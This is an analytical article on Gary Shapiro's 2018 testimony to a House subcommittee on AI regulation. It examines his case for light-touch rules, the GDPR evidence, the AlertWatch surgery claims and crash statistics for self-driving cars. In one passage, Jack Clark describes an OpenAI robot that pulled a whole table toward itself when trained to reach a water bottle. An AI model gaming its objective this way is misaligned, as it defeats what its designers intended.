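# Gary Shapiro's 2018 House testimony on AI regulation

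## The hearing and its witnesses

On April 18, 2018, Gary Shapiro, president and chief executive of the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), testified about artificial intelligence before the Subcommittee on Information Technology of the US House of Representatives. CTA is the trade association for American consumer technology companies, and it owns and runs CES, the technology trade show held in Las Vegas each January. Shapiro's written statement, *Testimony of Gary Shapiro*, argued that the United States led the world in AI and could keep its lead through private enterprise, government research and light regulation. The other witnesses were Jack Clark of OpenAI, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI and Ben Buchanan of Harvard. The hearing lasted 95 minutes, and no bill was on the agenda.

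### The "Game Changers" series

The hearing was the last of three that the subcommittee held from February to April under the title "Game Changers". Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). In his announcement of the series, on the page for Part I of the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), Hurd gave the goal as keeping the United States "the world leader in artificial intelligence technology". In the same announcement, Shapiro thanked Hurd and predicted that the hearings would help lay the groundwork for "smart AI policies", so CTA had publicly supported the series before Shapiro, its president, testified.

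Part I, on February 14, was mostly a primer. Witnesses from Intel, Nvidia, Georgia Tech and the Allen Institute for AI explained what the technology could do and what they wanted from Washington. The House Oversight Committee later listed their main requests as access to government data, investment in research, and more teaching of science and computing. Witnesses also made some of the arguments that came up in Part III. Amir Khosrowshahi, chief technology officer of Intel's AI products group, urged members to "use a light touch", according to the committee's transcript, and warned that heavy regulation would only disadvantage Americans. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, instead emphasized the need for algorithms that people could inspect and that could explain their decisions.

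Part II, on March 7, dealt with the government's own use of AI. The witnesses were officials from the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, the General Services Administration (which handles much federal purchasing), the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security. Hurd wanted AI to make dealings with federal agencies faster, cheaper and more secure. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Kelly said that President Trump's proposed budget would cut research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent, and that the country was losing AI talent because of the administration's hostility to immigrants. In his own testimony, Shapiro also treated federal research and skilled immigration as necessary for American leadership.

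According to the House Oversight Committee, the purpose of Part III was to examine what government and business might each do about the challenges of AI, and to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a government role in addressing bias, ethics, global competitiveness, privacy and transparency. The whole series dealt with the question "what is the appropriate role of the government".

The subcommittee had limited power to act on the witnesses' answers. Its parent committee, Oversight and Government Reform, chiefly examines how the federal government works, and other committees handle much of the law that would bind AI companies. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who questioned the witnesses, said that the Judiciary Committee, "one door down", controlled the question of limiting companies' liability. Hurd promised a summary of the series with recommended steps, which became a report that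 September.

### CTA and its president

CTA said it had more than 2,200 member companies in 2018, 80 percent of them small businesses and startups. The rest included some of the world's best-known brands. The association said it represented a $351 billion industry that supported more than 15 million American jobs. Because the 80 percent is a share of members rather than sales, it gives little idea of which companies had the most money at stake in AI policy. In his statement, Shapiro described CTA's new AI working group, which brought together "the top companies in AI development and deployment" and some startups. The group planned to draft policy principles for the industry and agree on definitions of terms such as "machine learning".

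These companies had an obvious interest in AI rules because they made and sold the products that the rules would cover. Kelly's examples of devices that collect personal data were the smartwatch and the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the kind of products shown at CES. A privacy law could limit what data their makers collected, and a liability rule could decide who paid when an AI product did harm. Shapiro's official biography, which accompanied his statement, lists among CTA's aims "eliminating regulatory and tax burdens on innovators", along with skilled immigration and free trade. In his AI agenda, he asked Congress for much the same things, plus patent reform. CTA would have wanted a good part of this even without AI, though that doesn't make the requests wrong.

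CTA also stood to benefit from enthusiasm about AI. It had developed an index of AI and robotics shares with the stock exchange operator Nasdaq. The index started in December 2017, and an investment fund based on it began trading two months later. Shapiro mentioned both in his prepared statement.

He was also an experienced lobbyist. The newspaper *The Hill* had named him one of Washington's top lobbyists three years in a row, and according to his biography, he had testified before Congress "dozens of times". Eight years later, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) put the figure at "over 20", so the earlier count looks high. He had led the association since 1991 and remained its chief executive until May 2026, when Kinsey Fabrizio succeeded him and he stayed on as executive chair.

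Two parts of Shapiro's record are relevant to his testimony. He had opposed legal limits on new technology, first by defending the right to sell home video recorders and later by fighting SOPA and PIPA, two online piracy bills he considered a threat to free speech. He had also helped lead the move to high-definition television. He said the government had set the goal for that move and private industry had reached it without public money, and he offered this to Hurd as a model for AI.

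The members were friendly to Shapiro. Hurd had been to CES that January and thanked him for the show. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, called him Gary. Shapiro reminded the subcommittee that Issa had taken part in the television transition. Kelly, by contrast, put most of her questions to Buchanan.

### The other three witnesses

Jack Clark was strategy and communications director of OpenAI, then a San Francisco research organization whose stated purpose was to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. He also helped run the AI Index, a Stanford-linked project that tracks progress in the field, and had recently co-written a report on malicious uses of AI. He later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic and, according to the company, now leads its research institute as Head of Public Benefit.

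Terah Lyons ran the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several of the largest technology companies had set up with universities and civil society groups to work out good practice for AI. It had more than 50 partner organizations by then. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Terah Lyons*, she had overseen policy on AI and other new technologies in the Obama White House as an adviser to the US chief technology officer. She joined the bank JPMorgan Chase in January 2024 and became its global head of AI policy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons*.

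Ben Buchanan was a postdoctoral fellow at the Belfer Center, a research center on science and international affairs at Harvard Kennedy School. He studied how states use technology, especially in cyberattacks, and had just co-written a guide to machine learning for policymakers. He later coordinated the Biden administration's work on AI as a White House special adviser, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

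Buchanan was the only one of the four witnesses who did not speak for a technology organization. Lyons's group included civil society members, but no consumer organization or labor union had its own witness at any of the three hearings. The people whose data and jobs were under discussion relied mainly on members of Congress to speak for them, which limits what the witnesses' apparent agreement shows. The witnesses still disagreed on a good deal, including how far existing rules would suffice.

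### Washington in April 2018

Congress had passed no general law on AI. Companies that used it were subject to older laws, such as the medical privacy rules known as HIPAA, and to agencies with broad powers, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. One pending bill, the AI JOBS Act, which Intel had endorsed at the first hearing, would only have directed the Labor Department to study how AI displaces workers and to work with Congress on recommendations.

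The executive branch had studied AI more than it had regulated it. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the House Oversight Committee would cite in its own report on the hearing series, and other AI reports came out the same year. Shapiro wrote that China's 2017 national plan, which aimed for a $150 billion AI industry by 2030, in many ways mirrored the Obama administration's recommendations. China had also announced a $2.12 billion government-funded AI research park in Beijing. France had unveiled its own plan only weeks before the hearing, and Shapiro, who had just returned from there, told the subcommittee that it was "the talk of France".

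Privacy was the more pressing worry that month. The public had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users, potentially to promote Donald Trump's candidacy for president. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had answered questions about it in Congress the week before. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a strict law on the collection and use of personal data, would apply from May 25. It would also cover American companies, including CTA's members, that offered goods or services to people in the EU.

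According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Hurd began with the benefits of AI, such as describing the surroundings to people with impaired vision and helping doctors to target cancer treatment. He then warned that AI could make video clips of people saying things they had never said, and could raise cyberattacks to "disastrous levels". He listed bias, privacy, ethics and the future of work as problems at home. He also said that both allies and possible adversaries abroad wanted to dominate the field, and he did not think American leadership was a foregone conclusion.

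Kelly concentrated on privacy, cyberattacks and jobs. She said that AI systems need vast amounts of data to give precise results, and that much of this data is personal. She reminded the panel of the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, in which hackers obtained the records of more than 140 million Americans, and quoted the warning in Clark's report that AI would make cyberattacks more effective and harder to trace. On jobs, she cited two alarming forecasts and said that Congress should start to develop laws to help displaced workers. On privacy, she said that "clearly, consumers need and deserve new protections," but left open whether these should come from Congress or from industry.

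Kelly asked more of the witnesses than Hurd, who had asked what government and business should each do. Kelly took it as settled that the present arrangements fell short, so a witness who favored few new rules had to explain what would protect people instead.

### Written and spoken testimony, and three terms

Witnesses at a congressional hearing usually file a written prepared statement for the record, then give a shorter oral statement and take questions from members. Hurd put all four witnesses under oath, asked them to keep their oral statements to five minutes and entered their full written statements in the record.

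Shapiro's written statement and spoken testimony differ in places. He wrote that private-sector leadership succeeds with the support of "government research and light-touch regulation", but when he spoke, he replaced government research with "a qualified talent pool". He also reduced his written requests on trade, immigration and patents to a single sentence. His remarks on GDPR are not in the written statement because he made them in reply to questions. Anyone who relies on one version will miss part of what he told Congress, which is easy to do because the Government Publishing Office's plain-text transcript marks the prepared statements as unavailable graphics.

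Light-touch regulation means few and flexible government rules, which leave most decisions to companies and existing law. Shapiro did not define the term for the subcommittee, and it could describe a short statute with broad goals or no new AI rules at all.

Industry self-regulation means rules that companies agree on among themselves, without a legal mandate. Shapiro's example was CTA's work on wearable health devices such as fitness trackers. The association had brought the manufacturers together, and they had voluntarily agreed to explain clearly what they did with customers' data, to let customers opt out, and not to sell the data without permission.

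A safe harbor is a legal provision that limits a company's liability if it follows specified practices. Issa raised the subject using the example of a lathe built in 1932. About fifty years later, a man lost a limb on it and sued the manufacturer, and lawmakers then barred courts from judging old machines by new standards in such suits. Issa wanted something similar for companies that followed the best practices of their day in handling data, and Shapiro said that "some safe harbors" would be welcome. Unlike self-regulation, a safe harbor requires a law, and somebody has to decide which practices qualify.

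## The case for light-touch regulation

Shapiro's argument against heavy AI rules rested mostly on American history. The case that Shapiro made in his prepared statement runs like this:

1. The United States leads the world in AI, in research and in commercial products.
2. It could lose that lead, because China has a national plan to overtake it and other countries are competing too.
3. Private companies under light-touch regulation gave the country the internet and a dominant technology industry, and the same approach can keep it ahead in AI.
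4. Congress should therefore make sure that AI "isn't singled out for unnecessary over-regulation", and the country does not need "a high-profile, top-down initiative from the federal government".

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is hard to test. American technology companies grew up under few rules, but they also had other advantages. When Hurd questioned him, Shapiro credited the First Amendment, diversity and a culture of questioning, and called the country's willingness to take risks with information only "part of it". If light regulation was one cause among several, Congress might be able to tighten the rules a good deal before the country lost anything.

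The fourth step is vague because nobody favors unnecessary over-regulation, and Shapiro gave no test for telling necessary rules from unnecessary ones. The phrase "singled out" is more definite, since it suggests that AI should face the same law as other products. But a member of Congress could agree and still vote for a strict privacy law that covered every company.

The spoken version of the formula replaced government research with a talent pool. The change was deliberate, because Shapiro (2018) used the same version the next day in *How America can Prepare for and Embrace the AI Revolution*. The written version fits the history better, because the internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department paid for, and any account of how America came to lead should include public money. Shapiro hadn't dropped the idea entirely, as his written agenda still asked for industry and government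 to collaborate on "critical research".

### What he wanted from government

Shapiro wanted the government to act. He asked for rules that were "flexible and adaptive", a phrase from the industry experts CTA had interviewed for its AI report. He also wanted Congress to settle on goals before it looked for "immediate solutions". The goals he proposed were American leadership, progress on problems such as health care and road safety, and respect for privacy.

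Shapiro closed with modest requests. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he suggested that federal agencies buy more AI and specify the results they wanted, not the technical details. He also suggested a "sense of Congress", a resolution that states an opinion without changing the law, to set a national goal such as cutting automobile deaths by a certain date. He invited the subcommittee to hold field hearings in places with a lot of technology, such as CES.

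A national goal set by the administration, with a deadline and support from both parties, is in some tension with his written statement, because it looks rather like a high-profile initiative from the top. The two are compatible if the government only names the goal and companies choose how to reach it, which is how Shapiro described the move to high-definition television. But someone still has to pay for research and check progress. Hurd had asked who in government should direct AI investment, and Shapiro answered at length without naming anyone.

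### Privacy, GDPR and HIPAA

Shapiro spent most of that answer on privacy. He placed the United States between China, where he said citizens had practically no privacy, and Europe, which he said used privacy "as a competitive tool against other countries". He called GDPR "arguably bold and unfortunate" and predicted it would hurt both American and European companies. He then said "it's also going to kill people", because hospitals in the same region might not be able to transfer medical information to each other.

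Shapiro also did not favor the HIPAA medical privacy rules as a model. He preferred to ask what information a given situation warranted, and thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had a broad enough mandate to do "a pretty good job". He said CTA's research had found that Americans would give up personal information for a greater good, such as health or their children's safety. His example was his own grocery store, Kroger, which knew everything he bought and sent him coupons he valued.

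The bargain with Kroger is fair only if the customer understands it, and Shapiro admitted that customers often do not. He told Connolly that businesses had a duty to explain clearly what they did with people's data, and that "frankly, we haven't done a great job at it". He had long since stopped reading website agreements. He said he would rather click on a platinum, gold or silver privacy standard, which government could help create.

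To argue that strict privacy law does harm, Shapiro said that Europe had "maybe a handful" of unicorns, private companies valued at a billion dollars or more, while the United States had over 150. GDPR can't explain that gap, because it had not yet begun to apply. He could have pointed to Europe's older rules, since GDPR is best understood as an extension of a 1995 directive, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). But that also makes GDPR less of a change than he implied. Venture capital is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Annual venture capital investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States over the past decade, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025).

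### What happened after GDPR

Economists have since tested parts of Shapiro's forecast, and his warning about European companies has held up fairly well. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States in roughly the first year of the GDPR, according to INFORMS, which publishes the journal *Marketing Science*.

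Later work suggests that American investors did most of the pulling back. The NBER summary describes an analysis of 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, in which EU deals led by US investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested by 13 percent. The researchers found no statistically significant fall among EU investors, and the American retreat eased over time. (Two of them, Jia and Wagman, acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a policy research group.)

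In a revised version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared venture investment before and after GDPR, in Europe and the United States, and in industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't. Combining the three comparisons helps to separate the effect of GDPR from other changes in Europe or in data-heavy industries at the time. They found a 19.2 percent relative decline in funding rounds with US investors but no EU investors in the European industries most exposed to the law.

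The effect on apps looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones then fell by half. It also used a model of the app market to estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gains in privacy.

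Weekly web visits also fell, by 4.88 percent after three months and 10.02 percent after eighteen, according to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which used data on 6,387 websites. Nearly a quarter of the sites ended up with significant gains, while the smallest sites were among those that lost most.

This last result fits poorly with Shapiro's suggestion that GDPR might be a way to shut foreign competitors out of Europe. If small sites lose most, large platforms are likely to gain on them, and many of the largest are American. *The European Union general data protection regulation* likewise argues that the law favors companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that don't. American companies did bear costs (Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023), but the law seems to have done a poor job of protecting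 European industry.

The most useful overall assessment is *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein's (2026) review of the economic research. They found surprisingly few studies on the subject and significant flaws in some of the better-known papers, but still concluded that GDPR was, on balance, having a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe. It also had some positive effects, though European firms seemed to have gained little from them. One may be on privacy technology, as IAPP's *Academic report* gives a 50 percent rise in investment in European startups working on privacy and security.

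Nearly all of this research measures what GDPR cost businesses, because deals and apps are easier to count than benefits to the public. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* quotes a literature review by the economist Garrett Johnson, who found that most studies recorded harm to firms but some recorded "objective privacy improvements". Shapiro was largely right about the costs, but that doesn't settle whether the law was worth having. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package that would change parts of the law, and talks on the data part were due to run into early 2027, according to Paal (2026), in *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen*.

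Shapiro offered no case or estimate to support his claim about deaths, and the studies above counted deals, apps and visits. GDPR allows health workers to use patient data for diagnosis and treatment without consent, and allows its use to save the life of someone who is unable to consent. A cautious hospital might still refuse a transfer that the law permits, so the worry wasn't absurd. But minutes later Shapiro and Issa described similar problems in the United States that were unrelated to GDPR. Shapiro complained that American doctors could not easily exchange records either, and Issa said that incompatible systems had contributed to the deaths of veterans.

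### The three precedents

Shapiro gave Hurd three cases where he thought the government and industry had got the balance right: high-definition television, internet commerce, and privacy rules for wearable devices.

Television is the weakest of these examples of light regulation. Private companies developed the digital system largely with their own money, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted it as the national broadcast standard in 1996. In 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to build digital tuners into nearly all new sets. Shapiro's association, then called the Consumer Electronics Association, sued to stop the order and lost in a federal appeals court in 2003. Congress then set a date for the end of analog broadcasts and funded $40 coupons toward converter boxes for old sets. It budgeted up to $1.5 billion for the coupon program and added up to $650 million in 2009.

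Shapiro's "no spending of government money" is therefore true, at most, of the technology itself. Even if the coupons were for the switch to digital and not for high definition as such, broadcasters needed the digital channels to send high-definition pictures over the air, and the government drove the switch with a mandate, a deadline and a subsidy. The transition worked, and it is a decent argument for national goals, but it is much weaker evidence that industry will reach them if left alone.

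Internet commerce fits his formula better. Shapiro had served on a Virginia commission that drew up policy for online business, and he remembered it as bipartisan, with clear goals. Companies did build the industry under few rules specific to it. But one of the most important policies was a federal law, Section 230, passed in 1996, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Cambridge Analytica also obtained its Facebook data under this light regulation, so the precedent includes the failure that most worried members that month.

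The wearables agreement is the only one of the three that was actually self-regulation. Shapiro told Issa that he was not aware of any data breach involving personal wearables since the companies had agreed on their rules. That is weak evidence that the rules worked, since a company can avoid a breach and still explain its data use badly or sell data without permission. His claim also depends on what counts as a breach involving wearables. Three weeks before the hearing, Under Armour had disclosed a breach of about 150 million accounts at MyFitnessPal, its food and exercise app, which can be linked to fitness trackers.

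Existing law can give voluntary rules some force, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. Issa thought the agency was good at enforcing a standard once industry had produced one, but much worse at writing one in advance. He asked how industry would get to a simple privacy standard, given that Congress was not going to mandate it.

In his most important concession, Shapiro replied that he was "not personally convinced" that industry could come together on the agreements people click through online without some concern that the government would step in. "Sometimes the concern that government will act does drive industry to act", he said. This weakens much of the case for leaving things to companies, because if self-regulation depends on a credible threat of law, a Congress that promises not to regulate AI makes self-regulation less likely.

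### The safe-harbor exchange

Issa preferred to offer companies a safe harbor as a reward, which would make the law "nonpunitive if you're doing the right things". Shapiro agreed that companies would welcome the certainty, and gave credit cards as an example. He said that Congress had limited a cardholder's liability to $50, and that this had helped people get over their fear of moving from cash to cards.

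The credit card example supports a different policy from Issa's safe harbor. The $50 limit, which Congress passed in 1970, reduces uncertainty for customers by capping their losses when someone else uses their card without permission. Most of the remaining loss falls on the card company, which gives it a strong reason to prevent fraud. Issa's safe harbor would reduce uncertainty for the company by protecting it from liability, and could leave the customer with the loss. A closer match for AI would be a cap on what consumers can lose when a company mishandles their data, which Shapiro didn't propose. He did say that a safe harbor would be "a very difficult thing to do", especially for privacy and leaks.

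When Issa asked whether anyone on the panel objected, Lyons said she had no comment on safe harbors specifically. Buchanan supported them if they rewarded practices that really protected privacy and security, but said companies were far from such practices. He saw a danger that everyone would agree on weak ones. "We should not lock in the status quo and think our work is done", he said.

Issa replied that a safe harbor locks in a standard only for products made at that time. The maker of a Model T should not have to meet today's standards, even though newer cars are safer. This argument works for what he called a "fire-and-forget" product, which the maker no longer owns or controls. It works much less well for a company that keeps its customers' data for years and can update its software every week. In Issa's own example, a worker injured by a fifty-year-old lathe could still sue the employer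 for failing to update it. A company that holds personal data looks more like that employer than like the lathe's manufacturer.

### How the other witnesses differed

Clark came closest to rejecting Shapiro's view that existing institutions would mostly be enough. He told the subcommittee that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient" because the technology was moving too fast. When Issa asked about export controls, Clark said that AI runs on consumer hardware and uses mathematics taught in high schools everywhere, so governments can't control it as they would a weapon.

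Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, wanted researchers, companies and officials to agree on norms, or shared ideas of right and wrong uses of AI. He did not ask for a new regulator. He argued that these norms could later become "templates for law", and that early work on them might spare Congress from "reactive regulation". His evidence was that researchers had exposed biased AI systems and that the operators had usually made substantive changes. This shows public criticism can work, at least where outsiders can detect the fault.

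Clark also wanted the government to measure AI, perhaps through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He pointed out that companies developing self-driving cars were keeping their performance figures secret. Shapiro said he liked the idea, but neither man said what should happen if companies refused to share the figures. Clark was more willing than Shapiro to see the results lead to rules. He said good forecasts would let the country "make the appropriate regulations before harm occurs".

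Lyons trusted best practices that many groups developed together. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), she explained that companies and nonprofits had equal representation on the Partnership on AI's board, and that the Partnership did not lobby. This approach included more groups than the industry self-regulation Shapiro had described, in which manufacturers made their own rules. It was also less developed. The Partnership had eight general tenets, and Lyons said its members still had to work out how developers could put them into practice.

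Buchanan gave the clearest reason to doubt that voluntary measures would be enough. He told the subcommittee that "technology cannot replace policy" and used privacy technology to show why. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise to people's data so that nobody can be sure about any one person, while the overall figures remain useful. Buchanan explained it with a survey that asks members of Congress whether they have committed a crime. Each member flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads, while on tails a second flip decides the answer.

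If the true share of criminals is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, because half the members tell the truth and a quarter say "yes" because of the second coin. So if 30 percent say "yes", the best estimate of the true share is 10 percent. A "yes" doesn't prove that the member who gave it is a criminal.

Companies could therefore learn a lot from data while exposing less about each customer. Buchanan wrote in *Prepared Testimony* that they used such methods too rarely, "especially when they conflict with short-term financial interests". He told Kelly that the methods also took great technical skill, but that some companies wanted to see the data because their business depended on it. Shapiro had no good answer to this incentive problem beyond his remark about the fear of government action. But Buchanan's own remedy was mild. When Kelly asked what Congress should do,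 he suggested that it start by measuring how companies stored and protected Americans' data.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group without a witness at the hearing, wrote to the subcommittee calling for algorithmic transparency, meaning that people should be able to find out how automated systems reach decisions about them. This would create a legal duty to disclose, whereas the witnesses had mostly talked about norms and good practice.

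### Predicting crime

Near the end, Hurd asked whether governments should be allowed to use algorithms to predict who will commit a crime, or to help decide whom to release from jail. Shapiro called the question "situational" and said it depended on the risk. He thought it made sense for airport security to use biometrics and analyze how people walked and talked. He was more doubtful about using algorithms in decisions to release people from prison, because officials had more time to decide and because of the history of racial differences in treatment.

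This distinction was reasonable, and it implied stricter limits for some uses of AI than for others. Shapiro did not say who should set those limits. His airport example covered the danger of missing an attacker but not that of flagging an innocent traveler.

Clark agreed that there might be specific cases, such as airports, but urged great caution. OpenAI had trained a robot to reach for a water bottle, and the robot learned to pull the whole table toward itself. He said a system that predicts crime might go wrong in an equally strange way, and nobody could easily find out. Lyons wanted the affected communities to be part of the discussion.

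Buchanan pointed out courts were already using such systems. He recommended ProPublica's reporting on bias in criminal sentencing, and repeated a description of machine learning as "money laundering for bias", because a computer can make a prejudiced judgment look impartial. He was most concerned that companies often kept the workings of sentencing systems secret as proprietary information. Defendants can't choose a different algorithm, so the market pressure that Shapiro relied on elsewhere in his argument gives them very little protection.

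## The claims about benefits, jobs and training

Shapiro's argument for light-touch regulation depends on AI being very useful, because a rule that delays a product for a year does far more harm if the product saves lives than if it does little. He therefore began with benefits, mainly in health care, and cited a forecast that AI would add over $15 trillion to the world economy. He discussed job losses at more length than any other harm, and proposed training workers in response. If the benefits are smaller than he told Congress, or the training doesn't work, the case for caution gets stronger.

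### AlertWatch and surgery patients

Shapiro's main health example was AlertWatch, software that gathers a surgery patient's data onto one screen for the anesthesiologist. He wrote that when the University of Michigan's health system tested it, heart attacks and kidney failure "were significantly lowered" and the average hospital stay fell by a full day. He asked the subcommittee to imagine the same results across the country, which would spend $3.5 trillion on health care that year.

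The published evaluation found no significant effect on heart attacks or kidney failure. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist at Michigan, and colleagues reported it in the February 2018 issue of the journal *Anesthesiology*, before the hearing. They reviewed six years of records for 26,769 patients, according to HealthDay's *Intra-op decision support system improves process measures* (2018). The anesthesiologist used AlertWatch for at least 75 percent of the operation in 7,954 cases and for less than that in 10,933 others from the same period. The remaining 7,882 cases dated from before the hospital had the software. All the patients were adults with advanced disease whose operations lasted at least an hour and who stayed in the hospital for at least two days.

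Care during the operation did get somewhat better. Very large ventilator breaths, which can injure the lungs, occurred in 28 percent of the AlertWatch cases and 37 percent of the cases from the same period in which the software was used less. Patients also received slightly less fluid, and the hospital charged $65,770 instead of $69,373. Patients spent less time with dangerously low blood pressure, a statistically significant difference, but the median was one minute in both groups. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but they did not assign the software at random, and anesthesiologists who kept it open may have been more careful to begin with. One author had financial ties to the company.

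The claim of a shorter stay has some basis. *OR decision support system greatly improves lung ventilation management, study finds* (Dubinsky, 2018) reported a stay one day shorter than in cases that did not use AlertWatch, but no effect on heart attacks or kidney failure. Qualcomm Life, the chipmaker's health care business, likewise claimed a shorter stay only in comparison with cases without the software. But *Decision support systems may improve quality of patient surgical care*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), reported no improvement in complications or length of stay. Most likely, the one-day difference comes from the comparison with older cases, when stays may have been longer for other reasons.

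The heart attack claim is harder to explain. AlertWatch's founder, Kevin Tremper, later summarized the study on a slide in *Decision Support* (2023). The slide listed heart attack rates of 1.5, 2.6 and 2.1 percent, apparently for the three groups, but marked both heart attacks and kidney injury "no difference". Perhaps someone gave Shapiro the raw heart attack rates, but that would not explain the kidney claim.

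Kheterpal told Dubinsky that the outcomes his team had studied were fairly rare, and that poor care after surgery could undo good care during it. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit. Doctors at Washington University in St. Louis later tested a remote "control tower", whose staff watched AlertWatch and advised the operating rooms. *Study protocol for the Anesthesiology Control Tower—Feedback Alerts to Supplement Treatments* describes their initial pilot, which was planned to include about 12,000 patients. Their full trial, from 2019 to January 2023, covered 71,927 operations and assigned operating rooms at random each day. The thirty-day death rate was 1.8 percent both with and without the tower's help, and the rate of kidney injury was 7.0 percent with it and 7.1 percent without. The tower's staff contacted clinicians about alerts in only 6.3 percent of the cases they were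 supposed to help, so the trial was a rather weak test of the software itself, but its results don't support the figures Congress heard.

AlertWatch was also a strange choice as an example of AI. Most of what the Michigan version did was arithmetic on published medical standards. Tremper, Mace and colleagues (2018), in *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care*, explain that the display turns yellow when a patient's fluid balance is off by more than 20 percent of estimated blood volume, and red at 40 percent. For men, the blood volume in liters comes from a formula published in 1962:

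0.3669 × height³ + 0.03219 × weight + 0.6041

with height in meters and weight in kilograms. In his 2023 talk, Tremper put calculations like this in a different category from alerts driven by machine learning.

Shapiro missed a better argument in the same story. Tremper had a working prototype in 2011 and wanted to study it by switching it on and off every two weeks. The university's review board asked whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. Clearance took five years and $500,000, by Tremper's account, and the study went on hold. That is a real burden of regulation, and it may also have prevented a stronger trial. But Daniel Sessler of the Cleveland Clinic wrote in an editorial published with Kheterpal's study that such systems should be formally tested, as a drug would be. The Michigan results tend to support him, because a hospital that judged AlertWatch by its effect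 on ventilator settings would have expected healthier patients too, which the study did not find.

### Self-driving cars and the 90 percent figure

Shapiro wrote that self-driving vehicles "may eliminate more than 90 percent of accidents caused by human error". He gave no source, but the number almost certainly originated with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Its investigators studied 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 percent of them, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, according to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015).

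The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events before a crash. If a driver brakes too late on a badly designed curve, the critical reason may be the braking, even though a better road would also have prevented the crash. NHTSA warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash. But the agency made that mistake itself before Shapiro did. Its website told the public that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" in a passage promoting automated vehicles, as Vice reported.

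Even a correct figure for human error would not show how many crashes a computer would avoid, since the computer might make the same mistakes or new ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, classified the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes from the same federal survey. Failures to see a hazard accounted by themselves for 23 percent of crashes, and drunk, sleeping or otherwise incapacitated drivers for another 10 percent. An automated car with good sensors should avoid those crashes. Most of the rest involved bad predictions, bad decisions such as speeding, or clumsy maneuvers. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), IIHS concluded that automation might prevent only about a third of crashes if the cars drove too much like people. One of its examples was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian,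 Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona a month before Shapiro testified.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since done much better than a third. In July 2026 IIHS published an independent comparison of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The gap was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

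Waymo's own figures are better still. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

These comparisons have limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect using crashes from all the driverless operators that report to the government. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66 percent of the human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44 percent when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the apparent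 gap in severity, but they don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

Shapiro's number was wrong as he presented it, but he was right to expect a large gain in safety. Waymo's figures for serious injuries on city streets even exceed 90 percent. So far, though, the gain is a result for one careful company rather than the general benefit of self-driving vehicles that he described. IIHS compared that company with human drivers who covered more than 4,000 times as many miles.

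The evidence that he was right also depends partly on regulation. Researchers can count these crashes because a federal order requires operators of automated vehicles to report them. The order doesn't cover mileage, which researchers need to calculate a crash rate and which only a few operators publish. IIHS has called for a national system that collects both crash and mileage data.

### The $15 trillion forecast

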